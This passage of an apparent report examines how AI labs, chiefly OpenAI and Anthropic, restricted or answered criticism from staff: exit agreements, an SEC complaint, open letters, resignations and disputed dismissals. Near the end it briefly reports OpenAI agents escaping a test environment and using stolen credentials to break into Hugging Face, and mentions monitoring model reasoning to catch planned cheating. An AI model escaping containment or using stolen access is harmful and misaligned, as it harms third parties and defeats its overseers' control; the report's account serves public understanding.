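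He therefore stood to gain only the ability to criticize OpenAI using public information and to talk about the exit agreement. He was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth for this. He wrote that he wanted to "retain my ability to criticize the company in the future" but wasn't sure yet what he would want to say.

Kokotajlo was free to discuss the agreement, and Piper cited his case in her first article. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of its publication, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would not take back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have lost nothing by refusing, though he could not have known that at the time.

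Other former employees besides Kokotajlo were free of the agreement. According to Scholl's post, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger had either refused to sign it or never been asked to. Scholl also estimated, from an incomplete list of former staff, that more than 500 people may have signed. Nobody outside OpenAI has counted the signatures.

### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

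OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this was a change in policy, as they understood it. When she asked a spokesperson whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman posted an apology on 18 May. He wrote that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity", but that the exit documents had included a provision about cancelling equity that should never have been there. He said of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have," and added that his team had already spent about a month fixing the paperwork.

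The leaked documents don't contradict Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but they don't make it very reassuring either. If a company threatens 100 people and 99 of them sign and keep quiet, it can spare the last one and truthfully say that it has never carried out the threat.

His statement that he hadn't known is harder to accept. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures were his. He therefore had the chance to read the equity terms, but a chief executive may sign many long documents drafted by lawyers without reading every clause. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and the company did not directly answer.

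Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, signed the separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. In a message to staff, he said the provision had been there since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement containing the non-disparagement terms.

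OpenAI staff used these terms to press people to sign, citing the threat to equity in emails to those who wanted more time. When a former employee challenged the first threat with a lawyer's help, the company sent new documents containing another threat. An old clause that nobody had noticed would not explain these actions. There is strong evidence that OpenAI pressed people to sign, but weaker evidence that Altman knew how, because Vox could not establish who had authorized the threat about tender offers.

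### The release of former staff

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement terms. OpenAI also said it would remove these terms from its standard exit paperwork.

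OpenAI made an exception for cases where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. In a comment on Scholl's post, Piper wrote that the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees. If she was right, some of the people who knew most about OpenAI's early safety decisions were still barred from criticizing it.

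OpenAI told some former staff by email that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms. It told others that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, a statement of intent that might not bind it later. One former employee who had moved to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, noted that the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties. It was unclear whether an email from one side was enough.

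OpenAI released another former employee, who had left before it began granting equity, from the ban on criticism but not from the duty of secrecy. He thought he still couldn't reveal that the ban had existed, so he asked the personnel office for permission to mention the agreement, and got it. He wondered whether others were keeping quiet because they thought the same.

By early June, only five people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Scholl and his co-author worried that most of the others were still bound. Piper disagreed. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her they had received it, as did many others she spoke to afterwards. Apart from people with mutual terms, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released. Her evidence is better than a count of public statements, since most people don't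 want to publicize their contracts.

The memo left OpenAI's control over tender offers in place. The company told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it didn't expect this to change. But it did not promise to continue the practice, and its statement covered people who joined a competitor without mentioning people who criticized OpenAI.

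### The SEC complaint and the letters from Congress

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces the laws protecting investors. One or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint, and on 1 July their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, wrote to the SEC's chair asking for an investigation. The letter leaked twelve days later. Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, listed the alleged violations in a press release, KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

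- the non-disparagement terms made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations;
- employees needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities;
- employees had to keep agreements confidential even if the agreements themselves broke securities law;
- employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the rewards have totaled more than $2.2 billion for some 444 people since 2012. The average is about $5 million, nearly three times Kokotajlo's equity, although a few very large awards probably pull it up. An employee who waived the reward would give up money that might have made up for the equity they risked by reporting.

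Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell current and former staff about their right to report violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), the company also said it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents since. OpenAI's reply addressed the complaint about non-disparagement more directly than the complaints about prior consent and waived rewards.

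Members of Congress from both parties then wrote to Altman. In July, five senators asked him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any terms that penalized employees for raising concerns, among other questions about safety. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, asked for copies of the revised agreements. He also asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 and how many times employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent their own letter a week later.

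Grassley's question about permission was useful because, if OpenAI required its consent, it should have had a record of each request and its answer. But a total of zero would have been hard to interpret, because employees who feared losing their equity were unlikely to ask. Grassley's staff had asked OpenAI for documents in two conversations in July but had received none by the time he wrote.

No SEC action against OpenAI over the complaint has become public, according to AIWI. The SEC often keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have investigated and closed the matter, or never opened a case. The political effect is clearer, since Grassley introduced a bill the following year to protect AI whistleblowers.

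### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic also used similar terms. In mid-2024, a LessWrong user said that the company had offered at least one employee a substantial sum to promise never to criticize it or reveal the promise. The user knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened to withhold vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the forum. According to AIWI, he said that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the existing agreements. Letting people disclose that they had signed avoided the problem that OpenAI's release had created for its early employee. AIWI also describes the promise more narrowly, as covering employees who raise safety concerns. If so, someone who criticized how Anthropic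 treated its staff might still have been at risk.

Anthropic's approach was much less coercive than OpenAI's, because an employee who refused its terms gave up only a severance offer, while one who refused OpenAI's stood to lose money they had already earned. It could still leave the public just as uninformed, since outsiders would hear nothing from an employee who signed and wouldn't know why. A court might also be more willing to enforce a clause that the employee had been paid to accept.

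### Would a court have enforced the clauses?

The simplest objection to OpenAI's agreement is that contract law normally requires each side to give something in exchange for what it gets. According to Vox, former employees who signed got only permission to keep their vested equity. If the equity was already theirs, OpenAI gave them nothing in return. A commenter in the online forum thread *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees* similarly argued that employees had known only that they would have to sign a general release, and that contract law generally doesn't let one side add a surprise term without offering something for it.

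OpenAI's best argument would probably have been that its incorporation documents had always made vested equity conditional on signing a release, so letting people keep it gave them something of value. But OpenAI would have had to explain why a release of legal claims should include a lifelong ban on criticism. The commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law, and no court ruled on the question.

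SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits impeding a person from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. The rule covers "any person", so it can apply to a private company like OpenAI. The SEC also enforces it against contract wording. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports.

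The rule protects only some AI warnings. Suppose a lab tells its investors that it tests every model for the ability to design a virus, and an employee knows that it skipped the test on the latest one. The lab may have misled its investors, so the employee can tell the SEC, even if the exit agreement forbids it. If the lab instead ran the test, told investors about the bad result, and released the model anyway, the danger to the public might be greater, but the employee would have no obvious securities violation to report. The rule also doesn't protect an employee who takes either story to a newspaper.

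California law has similar limits. Since 2022, it has required non-disparagement clauses in separation agreements to leave employees free to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. Employers must also tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have met that minimum, since a week normally has five working days, but it left very little time to find a lawyer and make a decision involving a million dollars. Bullock and Arnold point out that California's whistleblower statute protects only disclosures about violations of the law, a gap that the open letter of June 2024 criticized.

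Federal labour law offers another defence, because it gives employees the right to discuss their working conditions with one another and with the public. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in *McLaren Macomb* (2023) that an employer therefore breaks the law merely by offering employees a severance agreement with broad non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. The ruling doesn't cover supervisors, which could exclude the people who run a lab's safety teams. An engineer's complaint that managers punish people for reporting faults is plainly about working conditions, but a prediction that a future model will escape human control probably isn't. The Board also tends to reverse such rulings when a new president changes its members.

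Together, these laws gave a former OpenAI employee good arguments against the strictest reading of the agreement. Kokotajlo could probably have signed it and later safely reported a securities violation, but it is less certain that he could have safely published an essay calling OpenAI reckless.

### Why an unenforceable clause can still silence people

Bullock and Arnold argue that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a whistleblower even if the lawsuit would eventually fail. Suppose a former employee with $1.7 million in vested equity wants to publish a critical essay and thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the company will find a way to make the equity worthless. The essay has an expected cost of $51,000 before legal fees and will probably earn its author nothing, so many people would decide not to write it.

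People also have to know that a clause is invalid before they can ignore it. Kohn's firm, KKC, writes in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that its clients had not known their agreements were illegal. The firm has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because OpenAI's short deadlines made legal advice hard to get before signing, and the secrecy term discouraged people from discussing their agreements with each other afterwards.

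Some former employees said they had worried less about the law than these examples suggest. The one at METR had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and couldn't recall financial penalties affecting a decision. The person wrote that signing had probably had some effect, but mainly because they wanted to be known for keeping promises, so that labs would share confidential information. A clause can influence someone with that motive even if no court would enforce it.

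The same former employee thought other pressures suppressed more criticism than the clause did. Most of what insiders know is confidential, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public facts. Labs can also stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Hilton added that most people aren't inclined to criticize a former employer, and that some may never have noticed the clause. If they are right, removing it would lead to less new criticism than its wording suggests.

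Research on other employers suggests that legal limits on nondisclosure agreements matter. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, found that workers' reviews on Glassdoor, a website for rating employers, became more negative after California, Illinois and New Jersey stopped employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct. This is better evidence than anecdotes from people who felt silenced, because it includes workers who had never complained publicly about their contracts. But Glassdoor reviews are anonymous and cover every kind of grievance. An AI researcher with a specific warning would be much easier to identify, and might stay quiet even after a change in the law.

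### Did Boeing use similar terms?

It is unclear whether Boeing asked departing engineers to sign anything comparable. John Barnett, Sam Salehpour and the two authorized representatives complained about how managers treated them at work, not about exit contracts. This is weak evidence that such contracts were not Boeing's main way of discouraging criticism. Boeing may still have used them, since anyone who signed a secret agreement would have a reason not to mention it.

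OpenAI's method would have been harder for Boeing to copy because Boeing's shares are publicly traded, and a former engineer can sell them without asking the company. Boeing has used contracts in other ways in disputes with whistleblowers. It brought a breach-of-contract claim against Barnett, which failed, and his case ended in a confidential settlement. By then he had spent years describing the 787 factory in public, whereas OpenAI asked for silence before its former employees had said anything.

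## Open letters and resignations at AI labs

On 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called on AI companies to stop punishing people who warn the public about risks, even when, as a last resort, the warning contains confidential information. The open letter appeared twelve days after OpenAI began releasing former employees from their promises not to criticize it. Some of those former employees were among its thirteen signatories, eleven of whom were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind.

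Seven of the letter's 13 signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The other six, four current and two former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

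The anonymous signatures suggest that some OpenAI staff expected trouble if they signed openly, but they can't show whether OpenAI would have punished anyone. Nanda was in an easier position. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, collects the signatories' own explanations, and Nanda said in his that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed partly to make clear that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI.

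### The four principles

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to the following:

1. The company will not use or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
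3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They argued that whistleblower law leaves a gap because it mostly protects reports of illegal acts. Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. He thought it was well drafted but worried that commercial pressure would leave staff too little time to apply it. If a lab promised three weeks of tests before each launch and a manager allowed only five days, the lab might not have broken any law. The testers, bound by confidentiality agreements, could then complain only to the company that set the deadline.

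Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, thought the law was broader than this. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), he argued that about 45 states, including California, have "public policy exceptions" that can protect a worker who reports a possible catastrophe to the authorities, even if nobody has broken a law. If he is right, the testers in this example could go to a state official, but going to a newspaper would still be risky. The fourth principle was meant to cover that situation.

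### The argument over trade secrets

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", without saying whether it would adopt the principles. Google declined to comment.

Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, gave a fuller answer in a personal capacity. He supported some form of whistleblower protection but thought the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". By his account, lab leaders had always let employees talk publicly about the chance of an AI catastrophe, provided they didn't share confidential information. He argued that if safety researchers might later publish what they heard, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and the researchers would then find out about dangerous launches too late to object.

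Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that her experience had been different. She said colleagues brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But she was describing objections made inside the company, while Achiam was worried about people who would take secrets outside it.

The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process if one existed, so "carte blanche" overstates what they wanted. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. In practice the employee would decide, and might be wrong and might give useful information to a rival or a foreign government. thezvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far, and suggested that in a bad enough case an employee should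 break the rules and accept the consequences.

Other readers wondered what the signatories were warning about. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint to The New York Times: some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements could explain the lack of detail, but the signatories may also have had no specific misconduct to report.

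### Which principles the labs adopted

OpenAI has met much of the first request. It dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and withdrew a clause in its joining agreements that had put employees' vested equity at risk if the company fired them for breaching confidentiality. Anthropic's promise to stop using and enforcing non-disparagement terms also comes close to meeting the request.

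AI labs have done less to adopt the second principle. OpenAI had already opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024. OpenAI (2026) says that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some issues may reach the board's audit committee. It also says that employees may report to government agencies. But it doesn't mention the independent expert body that the signatories asked for, which an employee who distrusts the internal teams would want. Askell said in 2024 that Anthropic had an anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules.

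OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) defined AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies, which left the same gap the signatories had found in whistleblower law. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also invites reports of anything that could create "a serious health or safety risk" to customers, society or the company. On paper, a researcher can now use the policy to object to a release that is dangerous but legal. AIWI still advises people to consult a lawyer rather than rely on a company's commitments alone.

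OpenAI has rejected the fourth principle. Its current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and the company says others in its industry have the same restriction. The third principle is harder to assess, because any company can say it welcomes criticism. Labs that publish little are also hard to check. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees.

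### Why safety staff left OpenAI in 2024

The letter came during a series of departures from OpenAI's safety teams. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, resigned within days of each other. Their team worked on how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

Leike wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he added, in a post reported by Fortune (2024). He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former team member OpenAI had dismissed, said the company broke that promise. The records of computer use that would settle this are not public.

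Sutskever made no such complaint. He said he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him and was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. His statement is hard to interpret because he had helped to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier and may also have had a mutual non-disparagement agreement. He could have been sincere, bound by contract, or unwilling to reopen the dispute.

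Kokotajlo, who had left in April, said that he joined OpenAI hoping it would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, but that it never did. He said that he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo had been able to take his warning to the top of the company, and OpenAI tried to restrict him only when he left, with the exit agreement that he refused to sign. Saunders, who had worked on the superalignment team, also said that he resigned because he had lost trust that OpenAI would develop its systems responsibly.

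More people left over the summer. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left, and Kokotajlo said their exits had badly depleted the staff working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. The best known was John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who moved to Anthropic. He said he was leaving to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, and not because OpenAI had failed to support that work.

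Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team when he left. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) described the team's job as thinking about policies to help the company and society prepare. Brundage wrote that his research would be "more impactful externally". He thought it reasonable for a company to place some limits on what its researchers publish, but said that OpenAI's limits had become too much for him. This is closer to a complaint of silencing than anything Leike wrote, although Brundage expressed little anger.

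| What they said had gone wrong | Who said it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders heard their concerns and did not act on them | Leike, Kokotajlo |
| Safety work lacked resources | Leike |
| They lost trust in the company | Kokotajlo, Saunders |
| The company limited what they could say | Brundage (on publishing research), Kokotajlo (on leaving) |
| No public complaint about safety | Sutskever, Schulman |

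Most of these people had been able to argue with their managers. They left because they lost the argument, or because they thought they had won it and then saw nothing happen. OpenAI's leaders may have given them a fair hearing, or may have let them talk without ever giving a reasoned answer. An outsider can't tell which without knowing what Altman and his colleagues did with the proposals from Leike and Kokotajlo.

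OpenAI's reorganizations are also hard to interpret. The company disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI readiness team that October. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (digidai, 2026) recounts that it disbanded a successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026, after sixteen months. OpenAI may have wanted safety specialists to work alongside product staff, or it may have wanted fewer people whose job was to object. Three closures in under two years make the second explanation more plausible, but not certain.

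### Exits and letters in 2025 and early 2026

In 2025, former OpenAI employees wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Fortune, they asked them to halt a planned restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI later announced, after discussions with both attorneys general, that the nonprofit would stay in control. The letter may have helped, though other groups were campaigning for the same thing. Unlike the 2024 signatories, the former employees wrote to people with the legal power to intervene, and they could argue from OpenAI's published founding documents without revealing anything confidential.

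Many of the people who left OpenAI that year did not cite safety as a reason. digidai counts at least seven researchers who moved to Meta's superintelligence lab over the summer.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several researchers then resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. According to *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026), Zoë Hitzig explained in an essay for The New York Times why she had left OpenAI. She objected to its plans for advertising. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) treats both resignations as part of the same pattern as the earlier departures of xAI founders. But founders leave companies for many reasons, and Hitzig's objection to advertising differs from Leike's complaint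 about neglected safety research. Sharma's remark is hard to assess because he gave no example of what Anthropic had set aside.

### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

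Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Coxon also said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

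*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the researcher thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to move fast, though he did not claim it was fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build such systems.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and its employees have to stay for six before any of their equity vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He could have waited two more months, kept the first part of his equity and then said the same things, which is a good reason to believe that he meant them. But nobody at Anthropic had threatened to take the equity away. Anyone who left after four months, for any reason, would have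 lost it, whereas Kokotajlo had already earned the equity that OpenAI put at risk.

He still owned equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which could give him a motive to attack Anthropic. But he also attacked OpenAI, and an industry-wide slowdown would probably make his shares less valuable.

In the same interview, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." An angry former employee would have little reason to volunteer that he had seen no compromises, so his statement is probably true of what he saw. Four months is a short time, though, and someone who trains models doesn't necessarily see how executives decide to release them. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had also removed a pledge to halt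 development if it could not control the risks. If that counts as cutting a corner, Coxon's description of the company is too generous.

Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic and still worked there, answered the next day. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who led another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that he also agreed with much of Coxon's warning and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

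Because they work at Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks could confirm what their colleagues believe, but they did not confirm that the company was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger's phrase "trying its best" suggests that he disagreed with Coxon about this, or at least judged Anthropic less harshly. His 10 percent is a personal estimate, so it can't show how large the danger is. But Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, was willing to say publicly that his employer had no plan for the most serious risk from its own product.

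Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment on Coxon's posts. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that, within a week, the chief executives of frontier AI companies had called for a slowdown.

Congress also reacted quickly to Coxon. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it later that month, but it has not become law. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers gave no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the election.

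One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The members who believed Coxon mostly proposed rules for AI systems, not protection for employees who criticize AI companies. This was reasonable, because he had described a danger to everyone and had not accused Anthropic of mistreating him.

### David Robinson's complaint about speed

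On 3 October 2026, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had quit OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, which Hilton had worried staff would have too little time to apply.

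Robinson's complaint resembled the one Hilton had predicted. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He thought AI companies should copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (*OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). A week later, Robinson told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

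He could observe OpenAI's launches more closely than Coxon could observe Anthropic's, and he was describing the present instead of predicting the future. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its models from breaking out of their test environments, which the company itself had disclosed. However, OpenAI had put at least one warning from its tests ahead of its launch schedule. It had just cancelled the launch of a model that failed its safety tests, as *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out.

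Some people online were more interested in his money. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, quotes a commenter who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and have sold. That would be useful to know. Someone who has already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares risks less by speaking out, which might explain why they waited so long, though it would not make their account of the company false.

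### From a resignation to a claim of suppression

A resignation over safety can have several explanations, and people would need to rule out the others before concluding that the company was silencing its staff, as they often do.

Some safety researchers would leave AI labs even if managers listened to their warnings. If one in six AI researchers changes jobs in a normal year, a lab with 60 safety researchers would lose ten of them. If 20 left while the lab's other teams lost the usual one in six, something about the safety work was probably driving people out, but the cause could be a shortage of computing power or a rival with a bigger safety budget rather than suppressed warnings. The labs do not publish the turnover figures needed for this comparison.

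AI safety researchers also find new work easily, so a fairly mild disagreement can be enough to make someone leave. Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, joined the same startup, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Coxon's exit is better evidence of strong disagreement, because he gave up his equity and said he was leaving the industry.

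When researchers criticize their employer and keep working there, that is evidence against suppression, but its strength depends on what they criticize. Anthropic had long said in public that AI could be catastrophic, so Hubinger was mostly repeating the company's view in blunter words. A harder test would be whether an engineer could post that the company misreported a particular safety result, or that an upcoming launch should not happen, and keep their job. A much larger letter from July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to slow down automated AI development, is limited evidence for the same reason. Signing it was safer than signing the 2024 letter, because it asked for action across the industry and did not accuse the signers' own employers of silencing anyone.

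Achiam, who had defended OpenAI's informal rule that staff could discuss risks but not secrets, left the company in July 2026. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for mishandling sensitive information, he said the company should have explained what kind of information was involved. He still did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, so his objection to the 2024 letter seems to have been more than loyalty to his employer.

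People who leave without saying anything are the hardest to count. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement gave former employees a strong reason to keep quiet. Since then, their silence has had more possible explanations. The former OpenAI researcher who moved to METR said many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

### How Boeing's engineers left

Boeing's critics tended to stay much longer. Martin Bickeboeller filed complaints about the 787's suppliers five years apart. Sam Salehpour was still a Boeing engineer when he testified to the Senate, and one of the two authorized representatives with poor reviews stayed and used the company's complaint system. John Barnett tried to transfer to other parts of Boeing before retiring early. Ed Pierson and Curtis Ewbank, who warned about the 737 MAX's production and design, also eventually left. Hirschman's theory would predict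 that people with fewer other places to work try complaining before they leave.

The two groups also gave different reasons for leaving. If Barnett's account was true, he left because of retaliation. Leike, Coxon and Robinson said their companies had the wrong priorities, and none of them said a manager had forced them out. Their resignations are better evidence about how the labs weigh speed against safety than about how they treat people who object.

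Robinson's complaint is the closest to Barnett's, because both men said their companies put the schedule ahead of careful work. But Barnett's complaint was about physical parts, which the FAA could inspect at the factory. An investigator would need test results, deadlines and messages between the testers and their managers to check whether OpenAI took too little care over Robinson's 12 launches, and OpenAI has all of those records.

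## Disputed dismissals at AI labs

Two days before David Robinson announced that he had quit OpenAI, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three of its safety staff: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They think OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety first, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Similar disputes had already involved Timnit Gebru at Google in 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI in 2024, and Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI in January 2026.

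People who resign can give their own reasons, as Robinson did. In a disputed dismissal, the employer and the former employee give competing explanations, and the employer usually holds the records that would show which is right.

### The three researchers and the Hugging Face break-in

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the company's safety committees, described what the three had worked on. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another program can read it and may catch a model planning to cheat. Monitoring had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models, and Korbak was trying to find out why. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured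 arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let researchers from two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

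| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Employees of several labs, including 394 from OpenAI, signed the letter calling for tools to slow AI development. |
| Late August | METR published its report on the break-in. |
| 1 September | The Information, a technology news site, reported security concerns about a technique behind Astra. |
| 12 September | Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. |
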